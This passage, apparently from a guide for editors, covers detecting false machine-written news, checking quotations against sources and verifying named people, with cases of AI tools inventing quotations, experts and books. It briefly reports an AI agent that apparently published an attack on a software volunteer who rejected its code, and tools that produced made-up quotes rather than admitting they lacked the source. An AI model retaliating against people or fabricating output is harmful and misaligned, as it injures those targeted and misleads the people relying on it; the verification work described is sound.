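To rule out that the detector had failed because it was a poor program, Schuster and colleagues retrained it to separate machine text from human text. It did much better at this task.

| What the program had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True and false answers, all by Grover | 71% |
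| Original articles and articles with two altered statements | 53% |
| Original articles and articles with ten altered statements | 65% |
| Human answers and Grover's answers to the same kind of question | 83% |
| Human articles and articles with one sentence added by GPT-2 | 95% |
| Human texts and texts written entirely by GPT-2 | 94% |

The detector could pick up a single machine-written sentence at the end of a 500-word human article only after training on examples of that kind. Without that training, its accuracy on those articles was 37%.

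The 71% and 95% scores are hard to compare because they come from different texts by different models. The authorship test closest to the test of truth also used answers to questions about CNN articles, and the program scored 83% on it. That score may overstate how well style reveals authorship, because the human answers were phrases copied from the articles while Grover wrote its own sentences. In this experiment, the program was about 12 percentage points more accurate at using style to detect authorship than to detect truth.

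### How much depends on the models of 2019

Grover and GPT-2 are very old by the standards of this field, and nobody should expect the same percentages from current models. The reasoning behind the experiment has aged better. Suppose an editor notices some feature of style, s, in an article. The chance that the article is false should then change as follows:

odds of false, after reading = odds of false, before reading × P(s | false) / P(s | true)

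For a human liar, the fraction on the right may be well above one for some features. If a model writes true and false sentences in the same style, the fraction equals one for every feature, and the editor learns nothing from the style about whether the article is true. A better program would not help, because there is no difference in style to detect.

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025), researchers had a model write a true sentence describing the musician Paul Mounsey as coming from Scotland, then had it make the sentence false by changing only that phrase, so that he came from Ireland. The two sentences have the same style, so a reader can tell which is false only by knowing or looking up where Mounsey was born.

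Newer models contain far more factual information than Grover's detector did, and this may be the biggest change since 2019. A current model could well have learned that Fernandez was Argentina's president and mark the answer about Duhalde as wrong. It would then score above 71% without contradicting Schuster and colleagues, because it would be checking the answer against facts learned in training. This works for famous people and old events, but much less well for recent local news such as last night's council meeting.

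This reasoning assumes that the model writes true and false text in the same style, an assumption that could fail. Grover answered every question in the same way, without being asked to deceive anyone, and people sorted the answers afterwards. But when someone asks a chatbot for a false story, the request becomes part of the text that the model continues, and it could affect the wording.

### Classifiers that mistake machine style for falsehood

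Fake-news classifiers are programs that label articles real or fake, usually after training on examples of each. They have had trouble using style to do this even when people wrote all the articles. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) reports that Potthast and others (2018) used style to separate extremely partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but the F1 was only 0.46 for separating fake news from real news. The cues that Ott and others found in reviews may not carry over well to journalism, where the writer has a house style to imitate.

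Machine-written articles add a new kind of error. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write new false articles from the headlines and descriptions of false stories, mostly about celebrities. One headline said that Kim Kardashian and Kanye West were installing a panic room, and ChatGPT's version added a home spa. The researchers trained ten classifiers on these articles and on real and fake articles written by people.

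The classifiers apparently treated machine writing as a sign that an article was fake. On the celebrity stories, they detected at least 98% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of the human-written ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased real news, they classified only 24% to 60% of the paraphrases as real, depending on the classifier and the dataset.

This happened because every machine-written article in the training data was false, so treating machine style as a sign of falsehood always gave the right answer during training. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* found the reverse when machines had written all the real articles in the training set. In both cases, the program judged truth by authorship and failed when authorship no longer predicted truth. A newsroom that relied on the classifiers of Su and colleagues would reject true stories that reporters had tidied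 up with a chatbot, and would publish many false ones written by people.

Su and colleagues mostly fixed the problem by adding truthful ChatGPT paraphrases to the training data. The classifiers then classified 88% to 97% of such paraphrases as real, and nearly all of them also got better at detecting fakes written by people. This is the study's best evidence that a program can learn something about fake news beyond who wrote it, but it is weaker evidence that falsehood itself has a style. ChatGPT's true articles were rewrites of real news stories and its false ones began as fake headlines, so the two groups differed in subject and source as well as truth.

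### Possible cues in newer machine text

Finding signs of falsehood in current machine writing requires texts that are known to be false, and asking a model for misleading text doesn't reliably produce them. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked four models to write misleading narratives about recent events. Of the 10,794 results, they kept the 8,201 that GPT-4o-mini, one of the four, rated credible and worth sharing. Two people checked 150 of those and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The 8 were misleading because of a made-up statistic that the researchers' prompt had introduced. A program trained to recognise such texts might learn how models write when told to mislead, and would then flag many true statements.

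Some newer programs skip this training and ask a large language model whether an article is true. Lai cites research in which GPT-4 beat a specially trained classifier on two collections of claims and news, and another study in which a model's list of an article's "credibility signals" improved verdicts on whether it was true. But a model can draw on its own knowledge and the article's claims as well as the style, so good results don't show which of these it used.

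Lai tested whether writing style causes language models to mistake true articles for fake ones. Lai gave four recent models true articles from a collection of entertainment journalism and asked whether each was real or fake, without web access. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called true celebrity stories fake more often than true hard news, by 10.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 did so by 8.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. Lai then had the celebrity stories rewritten in the style of hard news, with the same claims. If style had caused the errors, they should have mostly disappeared, but they changed only a little and in no consistent direction.

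Style seems to cause fewer errors in the newer models than in the classifiers of 2023, at least on this collection. But the remaining errors had little to do with whether the stories were true. In a sample of these errors, Lai found that the models tended to treat claims about private life as impossible to verify and entertainment journalism as a weaker kind of reporting. An instruction to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news halved DeepSeek's errors but barely helped GPT-5.2.

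Style can still change a model's judgement. Kanaan and colleagues had five models rate the credibility of false notices and scam messages on a seven-point scale. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the messages with spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other typical marks of a scam, while keeping every claim the same. The ratings fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points, so the models rated the same false claims as more credible when they were neatly written. The effect might be smaller for news articles, but Lai describes a similar result for them. Wu and others found in 2023 that rewriting fake news in the style of reputable outlets lowered the F1 of leading classifiers by up to 38%.

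The later studies do not rule out some stylistic cues. A particular model, given a particular instruction, may well write its false articles a little differently from its true ones. But an editor rarely knows which model or instruction produced a suspect article, and a forger can have the text rewritten. I would be surprised if any such cue became dependable enough to replace checking the facts.

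### Two disputed opinion columns

A text can also be mostly machine-written and still express what its author thinks. Two columns published in August 2026 led to public arguments about this, and the newspapers involved took opposite positions.

Ricardo Hausmann's column in the Financial Times argued that some American tariffs are roughly equivalent to a tax on the foreign earnings of American companies. Pangram's score did not show whether the argument was his own, but his earlier publications strongly suggest that it was. Drezner (2026) points out in *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* that the column built on research Hausmann had been doing for more than 20 years.

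The Financial Times objected only to the process, since Hausmann had condensed his draft with AI against its code. According to Tobitt, the code permits this only in exceptional circumstances and with approval. The advantage of such a rule is that readers know what they are getting, and it applies to everyone, including a Harvard professor. Critics found the rule's limits odd. Ren LaForme of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, asked how condensing a draft differs from using AI to cut 200 words. Tofel (2026), in *Time for Some Ground Rules for AI and Writing*, agreed that contributors shouldn't break rules they know about, but doubted the sense of forbidding people to condense their own writing with AI.

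The Wall Street Journal published a column by Stanley Druckenmiller criticising the US Treasury's intervention in the bond market. When the news site NOTUS asked him about it, he said he now writes everything with AI, for the same reason he uses a calculator for maths. He denied that AI had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. Paul Gigot, who runs the Journal's opinion pages, said what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has "the standing and credibility to make it". The newspaper had known Druckenmiller for years and had no doubt that the opinion was his.

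The Journal added no disclosure to the column, even after Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the Journal found no breach of its policies and that its newsroom follows separate standards. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at Poynter, told Nover that the newspaper should at least have informed readers. *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* (LoGiurato, 2026) reports that some of the Journal's reporters and their union were also uneasy about the precedent. But the podcast host Joe Weisenthal noted that prominent people published columns written by their assistants long before AI, and that few people minded.

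The newspapers' dispute about honesty towards readers is serious, but neither position depends on whether the columns were accurate. The Financial Times' note alleged no factual error, and Gigot's statement didn't address the facts. To find out whether Hausmann was right about tariffs, an editor would have to examine the trade figures and his reasoning, just as if he had typed every word. The editor should also ask him to compare the shortened version with his draft, since a model can change a claim while condensing it. This second check is possible because the column has a real author who stands behind it.

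## Checking quotations

An editor can test a quotation more directly than almost anything else in an article, because it attributes particular words to a particular person. The editor first lists every quotation with its speaker, then finds the speech, transcript, post or earlier article it supposedly came from, and compares the wording. If there is no public source, the editor asks the reporter for a recording or notes, and asks the speaker whether the quotation is accurate. Software helps when there are hundreds of articles to check, but a patient person with a web browser can check a single article just as well.

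### Listing quotations and their speakers

Searching for quotation marks returns more than quotations, because writers also put them around titles, ironic words and terms they want to distance themselves from. Researchers call finding the quoted words extraction, and finding who said them attribution. *DirectQuote* (Zhang and Liu, 2021) presents a dataset for training programs to do both. It consists of 19,706 passages containing quotation marks, taken from articles that 13 English-language news outlets published between September 2020 and March 2021. At least three online workers looked at each passage to mark the quotations and speakers, and they found 10,279 quotations in total.

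The speaker had to be a named person or a pronoun, so that a program could link the quotation to someone specific in a database such as Wikidata. A vague attribution such as "many said" didn't count. About 15% of the quotations had no qualifying speaker, and an editor should be wary of those because there is no identifiable person to confirm them with.

Zhang and Liu also left out quoted fragments, such as a single adjective inside a reporter's own sentence, because annotators had trouble agreeing on them. An editor should still check these fragments, because one invented word in quotation marks can harm a speaker as much as an invented sentence.

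The programs in the study gave each word in the passage one of five labels: part of a quotation whose speaker comes earlier, part of a quotation whose speaker comes later, part of a quotation with no speaker, a speaker, or none of these. The best program, built on the 2018 language model BERT, found 94% of the quotations, and 82% of the quotations it marked were correct. The 94% matters more for checking, because an editor can dismiss a wrongly marked phrase in a few seconds, but a missed quotation goes unchecked.

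A current chatbot would probably miss fewer quotations, but it may reword them because it writes them out again when listing them. A labelling program can't change the words because it only marks positions in the article. Anyone who uses a chatbot should search the article for each quotation it lists before going further.

Attribution needs its own check, because real words can be credited to the wrong person, and a search for the wording alone would not catch such an error. In April 2026, the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool to make a new version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against a congressman. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that a sentence in the new version confused the experiences of different women, and that the original reporters reviewed the article and missed the mistake. The newspaper's owner said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses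 a statement should be attributed to.

### Finding the original words

Most articles give a rough source for a quotation, such as "in a speech in March". The editor should open that source and check that it contains the quoted words. Confirming that the speech took place is not enough, as a 2026 case at The New York Times showed.

*The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) describes an article the newspaper published in April about the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, securing a majority government. The article quoted the opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that the "turncoats" who had left his party for Carney's should "resign their seats tonight". A reader called Iris couldn't find the words in his March speeches and asked the reporter about them on the social network Bluesky the day after publication. The newspaper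 didn't correct the article until May 1, and a spokesperson blamed the delay on the reporter not using Bluesky regularly.

According to the spokesperson, the reporter had asked an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool supplied links to a video of a speech, along with a summary of it that looked like transcribed quotations. The links probably made the quotations look more reliable than they were, and only playing the video would have shown that he hadn't said them. The article now quotes an April speech, in which Poilievre said that "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". The editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), adds that he didn't call anyone a turncoat in that speech.

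A recording, if one exists, is better evidence than any transcript, because automatic transcripts contain mistakes and a politician's prepared text may differ from what the politician said. People edit written sources, so a sentence missing from a blog post today may have been there when the reporter read it. The editor should therefore also look at an archived copy from that time. Somebody who reads both languages has to compare a translated quotation with the original, because no program that compares characters will find a match.

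### Comparing the wording

The simplest test is exact matching, which looks for the quotation in the source character for character. It fails over trivial differences, such as curly quotation marks in the newspaper and straight ones in the transcript. A program can avoid this by first normalising both texts, which means converting quotation marks and dashes to a single form and ignoring capitals and extra spaces. Many programs also delete all punctuation, which finds more matches but occasionally hides a change in meaning. For example, "No, more money is coming" becomes identical to "No more money is coming".

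Approximate matching can find a passage even when the words differ. A program counts the smallest number of edits that would turn one text into the other, where each edit adds, deletes or replaces one character. This number is the edit distance. Because long texts have room for more edits than short ones, the program then adjusts for length:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

Scores range from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. The formula also works with words instead of characters, which makes it easier to work through by hand.

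Suppose the invented mayor Ilse Corrant says this 20-word sentence in a recording of the council meeting: *We will not raise bus fares this year, because passengers should not pay more for a service that runs late.* The table shows four ways an article might quote her.

| Outcome | Words in the article | Word edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verbatim** | "We will not raise bus fares this year, because passengers should not pay more for a service that runs late." | 0 | 1.00 |
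| **Trimmed** | "We will not raise bus fares this year." | 12 | 0.40 |
| **Altered** | "We will not raise bus fares next year, because passengers should not pay more for a service that runs late." | 1 | 0.95 |
| **Fabricated** | "Not a penny more until the buses run on time." | 18 | 0.10 |

An editor would want the scores in the two middle rows reversed. The trimmed quotation scores only 0.40, although every word is hers. The altered one attributes to her a promise she never made, yet it scores 0.95. A newsroom that accepted any quotation scoring above 0.9 would therefore print the false promise, and would query the trimmed quotation even though it is genuine.

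The score for the trimmed version is easy to fix. If the program compares the quotation only with the best-matching stretch of the recording, that version scores 1. No similar fix works for the altered version, because changing one word in 20 lowers the score only slightly, however much it changes the meaning. In a 100-word quotation, the same swap would score 0.99. Approximate matching is therefore good for finding the right passage in a long transcript, but a person then has to read the differences.

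Even if a quotation matches its source exactly, a checker needs to read the surrounding text. If the article had ended the quotation two words earlier, at "We will not raise bus fares", every character would still match, but a promise for one year would look permanent. Reporters also make harmless changes, such as dropping an "um", and newspapers differ on how much of this they allow.

### Searching a large collection

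Counting edits is practical with one speech, but slow with millions of documents. If an editor doesn't know where a quotation came from, a faster method is to cut it into short overlapping pieces and look each one up. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, do this with the QUIP score, a measure that Weller and others introduced:

QUIP = sequences in the text that also occur in the collection / all sequences in the text

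Each sequence is 25 characters long, counting spaces. The first covers characters 1 to 25, the second covers characters 2 to 26, and so on. Corrant's 107-character sentence therefore contains 83 sequences.

The speed comes from a Bloom filter, a long row of zeros and ones. To store a sequence, a program runs it through several fixed formulas, each giving a position in the row, and sets those positions to one. To look up a sequence, it runs the same formulas and checks the resulting positions. If any of them is zero, the sequence was never in the collection. If all of them are one, the sequence was probably there, though other sequences may have set those positions by chance.

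On a collection containing only Corrant's speech, her verbatim sentence would score 100%. The trimmed one would score 93%, because 13 of its 14 sequences match and the last ends in a full stop where the speech has a comma. If "this" is changed to "next", the 28 sequences that include any part of that word no longer match, which leaves 55 of 83, or 66%. The fabricated line would score zero. QUIP is better than edit similarity for this purpose because it penalizes cuts lightly and substitutions heavily.

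Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia passage answering a question about basketball awards, which scored only 94.1% against a collection that included Wikipedia, because of small differences in formatting and perhaps in version. A Llama 2 model's answer to the same question scored 3.9%, but its answers to a whole set of questions averaged 34.9%, even though nobody had asked it to quote anything. Stock phrases and memorized passages both produce matches, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a third of a quotation is genuine.

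The researchers developed this system to train models to quote Wikipedia more often, so using it to check news would mean adapting it. It can't score quotations under 25 characters, which rules out most fragments. A Bloom filter doesn't store the documents, so it can't show who used the words or where, and the editor still has to find the page after a match.

### Why the same meaning is not a match

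Programs can also compare what two sentences mean, usually by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. Such a program would probably rate Corrant's real sentence and the fabricated line about not paying a penny more as similar, since both oppose higher fares while the buses run late. The method is therefore useful for finding the passage a reporter may have had in mind. But a similar meaning should never count as confirmation of a quotation, because readers take quotation marks to mean that these were the speaker's words.

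Ars Technica, a technology news site, published quotations that might have passed such a test. In February 2026, it reported on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular piece of free software. He had rejected code from an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), and the agent apparently responded by publishing an attack on him. The article credited several quotations to Shambaugh's blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes one of them: "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". The sentence isn't in his blog, although it sounds like something a person in his position might think.

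Shambaugh noticed the error himself. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotations from his blog, which blocks AI programs, and that the chatbot made some up when it couldn't open the site. The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation. Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, reports that Edwards was ill in bed and tried an experimental tool meant to extract Shambaugh's exact words. When it didn't work, he turned to ChatGPT to find out why, and in the process he mistook a paraphrase for the original.

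By Shambaugh's account, the chatbot never had the blog's text, while by Edwards's, it was given all of it. Edwards was there, so his account deserves more weight. It is also more worrying for other reporters, because it means supplying the right document didn't keep the quotations accurate. Either way, searching the blog for a few words of each quotation would have exposed the problem in about a minute. Shambaugh had not edited his text after the reporters read it, an innocent explanation that a commenter on his post had considered.

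Ars Technica withdrew the article the same day, and its *Editor's Note* (2026) said that direct quotations "must always reflect what a source actually said". Edwards lost his job, and the site has since banned staff from using AI tools to generate, extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source. According to Tobitt, the ban covers paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views as well as direct quotations.

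The New York Times drew a narrower lesson. It wrote in its note that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned, which implies that using a tool to look for remarks was acceptable. I think a rule between the two would prevent most errors of this kind. Reporters could use AI to find a passage but would have to copy the words from the original. Ars Technica's stricter rule also covers paraphrases, which a program can't check by simply comparing characters and in which distortions are harder to spot.

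### Sources that do not contain the quotation

Peter Vandermeersch is a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC. In 2025, as a fellow at NRC's owner, Mediahuis, he began writing a newsletter about journalism in which he warned about the dangers of AI. Menno van den Bos checked the newsletter's quotations against the publications that Vandermeersch named as their source, and NRC published his investigation in March 2026. The Irish Times (2026) reports that 15 of the 53 posts contained quotations that weren't in those publications.

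Some of the coverage described this finding slightly too broadly. Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, wrote that Vandermeersch had reportedly fabricated expert quotations in 15 of 53 articles. A quotation that isn't in its stated source might come from another source and be carelessly referenced. The figure is also a count of posts, so it doesn't give the share of quotations that were false.

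The people Vandermeersch quoted supply the missing evidence for at least one post. He had written about a special issue on the future of journalism and quoted eight commentators as if from it, but none of them appeared in it. One of the eight, who wrote CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), searched for their supposed remark about "immersive knowledge" and found nothing like it.

Vandermeersch accepted that NRC was right. In *I am admitting my mistake*, he explained that he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, and that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR objects that nobody can paraphrase a statement that doesn't exist. That seems right for the special issue, though his explanation may fit some other posts. An editor can correct an altered quotation by restoring the original wording, or by removing the quotation marks if the paraphrase is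 fair, but can only delete a quotation that has no original.

He also admitted that he had known for months that some quotations were wrong and hadn't corrected them. Mediahuis suspended him.

In May 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske published an article about whether water treatment or a ban on pesticides was the cheaper way to keep drinking water clean. A reporter had meant to use an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier Berlingske article. According to Tobitt, the tool never received that article and produced made-up results instead of indicating that it had nothing to summarise. A person would probably have noticed that the article was missing.

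Aarli-Grøndalen (2026), in *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*, reports on a Berlingske article that quoted three experts. A journalist at another newspaper, Information, exposed the error by looking for them. Information couldn't find two of the experts, and the third was a real researcher who hadn't spoken to Berlingske. An editor who checked only that this researcher existed would have approved the quotation.

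Berlingske removed seven paragraphs, corrected two other quotations and suspended the reporter. It then hired an outside consultant to examine the reporter's other articles since the start of the year. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the consultant found no more errors of this kind, only small mistakes unrelated to AI in four articles, and the reporter returned to work in June. Other newsrooms could copy this review, because one invented quotation is a good reason to check a reporter's earlier work, even though it doesn't show that the rest is invented too.

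### Quotations from interviews

Editors can search newsletters and recordings of speeches for a quotation. If a quotation from a broadcast speech isn't in the full recording, it is almost certainly wrong. But much of what newspapers quote comes from telephone calls and conversations, which leave no public record unless someone publishes them. Failing to find a quotation from a telephone interview on the internet is almost no evidence that it was fabricated, because a genuine one wouldn't be there either.

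The editor should first ask the reporter when and how the interview took place and whether there is a recording. Interview notes are weaker evidence than a recording, since a dishonest reporter can write them afterwards, but they often contain details that an editor can check, such as a date or the name of a press officer who arranged the call. Many honest reporters don't record every conversation, so a missing recording isn't suspicious by itself.

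The editor should then contact the speaker, using an address or phone number that didn't come from the reporter. Tobitt reports that in 2025 The Grind, a Toronto magazine, challenged several freelance writers about their sources, and some gave it fake phone numbers and addresses for the people they had supposedly interviewed.

It helps to ask the speaker whether they talked to the reporter before reading out the quotation. People rarely forget being interviewed for a newspaper, but few remember their exact words a month later. Some will deny a remark that embarrassed them, and others may accept an invented one that makes them sound clever. Denying the interview is therefore much stronger evidence of fabrication than disputing the wording, and several such denials from unconnected people are close to conclusive. Asking people whether they had spoken to the reporter exposed the articles by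 Victoria Goldiee.

Contacting the people quoted had already exposed fabricated quotations in an early case. In 2024, CJ Baker, a reporter at the Powell Tribune in Wyoming, noticed odd-sounding quotations in a rival newspaper, the Cody Enterprise. He contacted people it had quoted, and they told him they hadn't said the words. Their denials gave him evidence, whereas the odd style had only made him suspicious. The reporter who wrote the articles admitted using AI and resigned.

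The Grind's editors asked their questions before the issue went to print. At Ars Technica, The New York Times, Berlingske and the Cody Enterprise, a quoted person, a reader or an outside reporter caught the false quotations after publication, usually through a check an editor could have made first. Editors can't call everyone they quote, so it makes sense to start with quotations that could damage someone and those in articles by writers the newsroom doesn't know.

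### Copies that seem to confirm a false quotation

Once a newspaper prints a false quotation, other sites may repeat it, and an editor who later searches for the words will find them in several places. The copies look like confirmation, although they all come from one mistake. The New York Times left the invented Poilievre remark uncorrected for more than two weeks, and anyone who checked it against the paper's website during that time would have found an exact match.

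Corrections don't remove this problem and can add to it. Cyca's article repeats the false Poilievre quotation to explain that he never said it. Shambaugh's blog now contains one of the sentences that Ars Technica made up, because he copied it there to deny it. A program that searched his blog, the source named in the original article, would now find that sentence verbatim, for a QUIP score of 100%.

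Quotations taken from books also need checking. In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum admitted that his book about AI and truth contained quotations that AI had made up or attributed to the wrong people. NextDraft's *Error Quotes* (2026) repeats his description of them as "a handful". A writer who copied one and cited the book correctly would still be repeating a false quotation.

An editor can avoid most of these traps by tracing each copy of a quotation to its origin and counting only the origins. Ten articles that all cite one newspaper count as one source. For a remark supposedly made in public, the editor can also limit the search to material from before the suspect article appeared. If Poilievre had said those words in March, a recording or report from March should contain them. If the search finds them only from the middle of April onwards, they probably came from the article.

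## Checking the people, organisations and works an article names

An article can contain invented people even if it quotes nobody. To check, an editor lists every person, organisation, place, work and date in the article, looks for an independent record of each, and compares that record with the article. A senator should appear in the official list of members, a nurse in the nursing register, a book in a library catalogue and a hospital on a map. The comparison matters as much as the search because false articles often give real people the wrong job or employer.

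### Listing names and finding records

In the first step, which researchers call named entity recognition, a program marks each name in the article and labels it as a person, an organisation, a place and so on. It relies on capital letters and on the surrounding words, which help show whether "Washington" means a president, a city or a government. An editor can mark up a single article by hand just as well.

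The second step, entity linking, matches each name to one record. A program collects all the records under that name and picks the one that best fits the rest of the article. Paul Simon, for example, is the name of both a singer and a former US senator from Illinois. In an article about the 1988 presidential primaries, the name almost certainly refers to the senator.

A program used for this check must be able to return no match. If it always picked the best candidate, it would link an invented economist called Paul Simon to one of the two real men with that name. A chatbot can do both steps, but it may make up the record, so the editor should open every record it cites.

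The editor then checks what the article says about the person or thing, such as a person's job, employer, town or dates. The person or thing may exist and fit the article, exist but not fit it, or the editor may not find them at all.

In January 2026, the website buzzreport247.com published an article about Alex Pretti, a nurse whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. According to the article, Lakeshore Medical Center had dismissed him three months earlier after complaints from patients' families. In *Fact Check*, written for the site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) compared the details with public records. Pretti was a real nurse, but a cabinet secretary, a senator and his union all said he worked at the Minneapolis VA hospital. The article gave his age as 42 when he was 37, and its photograph showed a different man. Google Maps listed no hospital in Minnesota with the exact name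 Lakeshore Medical Center.

An editor who looked up only Pretti's name would have found a real nurse and might have stopped there.

The editor's choice of record also matters. Somebody had circulated a search result that listed Pretti's nursing licence as expired. Lead Stories (*Fact Check*, 2026) couldn't establish which service had produced the result, but the Minnesota Board of Nursing, which keeps the official register, listed the licence as active on the day he died.

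### What a failed search means

A missing record is informative only if a real person or thing would almost certainly have one. The odds formula for features of style also applies here. An invented name usually has no record, so a failed search multiplies the odds that the name is invented by about 1 / P(not found | real). The table assumes a 5% chance of invention before the search in each case, and its rates at which searches miss real people and books are illustrative guesses.

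| Search that finds nothing | Share of real ones that the search misses | Chance of invention after the search |
|---|---|---|
| A senator, in the official list of members | 0.1% | 98% |
| A book, in a large library catalogue | 2% | 72% |
| A private citizen, on the web | 60% | 8% |

If a senator named in an article is missing from the list, the most likely innocent explanation is a reporter's mistake. The reporter may have misspelled the name, or the person may be a former senator or a state senator. If the editor rules these out, the senator is almost certainly invented.

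A real book may be missing from a catalogue because it is self-published or not yet out, or because the article translates a foreign title. Its absence is more suspicious if the author is well known and the catalogue has all of their other books. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list written with AI. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, 10 of the 15 titles and descriptions were false or wholly invented. The authors were real novelists. Isabel Allende, for instance, was credited with *Tidewater Dreams*, a novel she never wrote. Looking up only the authors' names would have found nothing wrong, but searching a catalogue for each author and title together would have exposed the list in a few minutes.

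A failed search for a private citizen means very little, because many people have no public profile or use a married name or nickname online. It is more suspicious if the article connects the person with something that normally leaves a record, such as a company, a court case or a national prize. It is less suspicious if the reporter has a photograph of the meeting or can put the editor in touch with the person.

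Several untraceable people are more worrying than one. If a search misses 60% of real private citizens, it will miss five real ones in a row only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Suppose a writer invents either all of their interviewees or none, and the chance of invention is 5% before any searches. Five failed searches would raise it to about 40%. This assumes that the searches are independent, which they won't be if all five people are, say, elderly residents of one village. Press Gazette used a pattern like this when it questioned a freelance writer's features for Wired and Business Insider in 2025. Most of the writer's published stories named people whose details Press Gazette couldn't verify online.

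### An article with eight names

The following article is made up, as are the results of the searches:

*Mayor Ilse Corrant will close the Quarrel Street library on 3 March. Dr Anselm Theaker, who studies reading at Norrish University, attacked the plan and pointed to his book* The Lending Shelf. *Dawn Hessle, a bus driver, said she had taught her children to read there. A charity, Open Pages, has offered to run the building.*

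| Name | Where the editor looks | What the editor finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Corrant | Council website | She is the mayor | Exists and fits |
| Quarrel Street library | Map and council list of libraries | The council runs it | Exists and fits |
| 3 March | Council minutes | The library closes on 31 March | Exists but does not fit |
| Norrish University | Government list of universities | It is on the list | Exists and fits |
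| Anselm Theaker | University staff directory | He is a geologist | Exists but does not fit |
| *The Lending Shelf* | National library catalogue | No such title | Not found |
| Dawn Hessle | Web search | Nobody of that name nearby | Not found |
| Open Pages | Charity register | It closed in 2022 | Exists but does not fit |

Five of the eight have a problem, some more serious than others. The date looks like a typing error. The charity may have reopened under another name, or the reporter may have relied on an old article, so the editor asks who made the offer.

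Theaker is the most worrying case. The article gets his field wrong, and the book it credits to him is missing from library catalogues, even though universities list nearly all of their researchers and libraries list nearly all academic books. The editor calls the geology department on a number from the university's website. Theaker says he has never written about libraries and that nobody interviewed him.

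The editor asks the library's staff to pass a message to Dawn Hessle, the bus driver with no public record. She calls back and remembers talking to the reporter, which shows that she is genuine. Theaker, the expert, has a university page but is not the person the article describes. If the editor had counted only the names that a search failed to find, Hessle would have looked more suspicious than Theaker.

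### Staff invented for the Electronic Frontier Foundation

EFF often comments on privacy and technology in the news, which may be why false articles often cite it. In June 2026, EFF reported that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts in two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. None of them worked at EFF. EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. After that, on June 9, the site quoted another invented person, Jared Cohen, as EFF's executive director.

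Searching only for the name Jared Cohen could have misled an editor, because a real Jared Cohen founded Google's technology unit Jigsaw. The editor needed to check whether a Jared Cohen ran EFF, which the organisation's own website would have shown.

The subjects of the articles were another clue. The technology site Techdirt reprinted the statement with links to the five articles. One was about police use of Flock cameras, an obvious subject for a digital rights group. Another was about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan, and another was about a 3D model of a video game character. Such a group would have little reason to comment on either of these.

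In an earlier case, from June 2025, the Arabian Post quoted Linh Nguyen, whom it described as a privacy advocate at EFF. Nobody at EFF remembered a colleague by that name, and EFF could find nobody with that name working in digital privacy. This case is slightly less certain because staff memories are weaker evidence than a payroll record, but the Arabian Post removed the article after EFF complained.

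An article that names real people can still be unreliable, so the works it cites need checking too. The technology site WinBuzzer attributed quotations to two real EFF employees and linked to articles they had never written. Its editor admitted using AI tools for research and citations.

### Names that models reuse

Language models sometimes give the people they invent the same few names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini for fictional experts, using sets of 30 prompts. One prompt asked for a researcher quoted in a news article about gene therapy. When asked for a single expert, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, named Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named Aris Thorne in up to 93%. When asked for a pair, Claude Sonnet 4 named Vasquez and Marcus Chen together 23% of the time.

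The director who supposedly announced Pretti's dismissal was called Dr Elena Vasquez. In *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing*, Maiberg (2026) reports that Research Gold, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work, had a founder with the same name. The company removed her from its website after Maiberg reported on it.

A name like Elena Vasquez is a reason to look closer, but real people have that name too. Brzozowski and Chung treated a named person as invented only if they could find nobody of that name in the stated field at the stated institution. Lists of suspicious names also go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model, used Vasquez in only 6% of its answers.

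### Experts with a web presence

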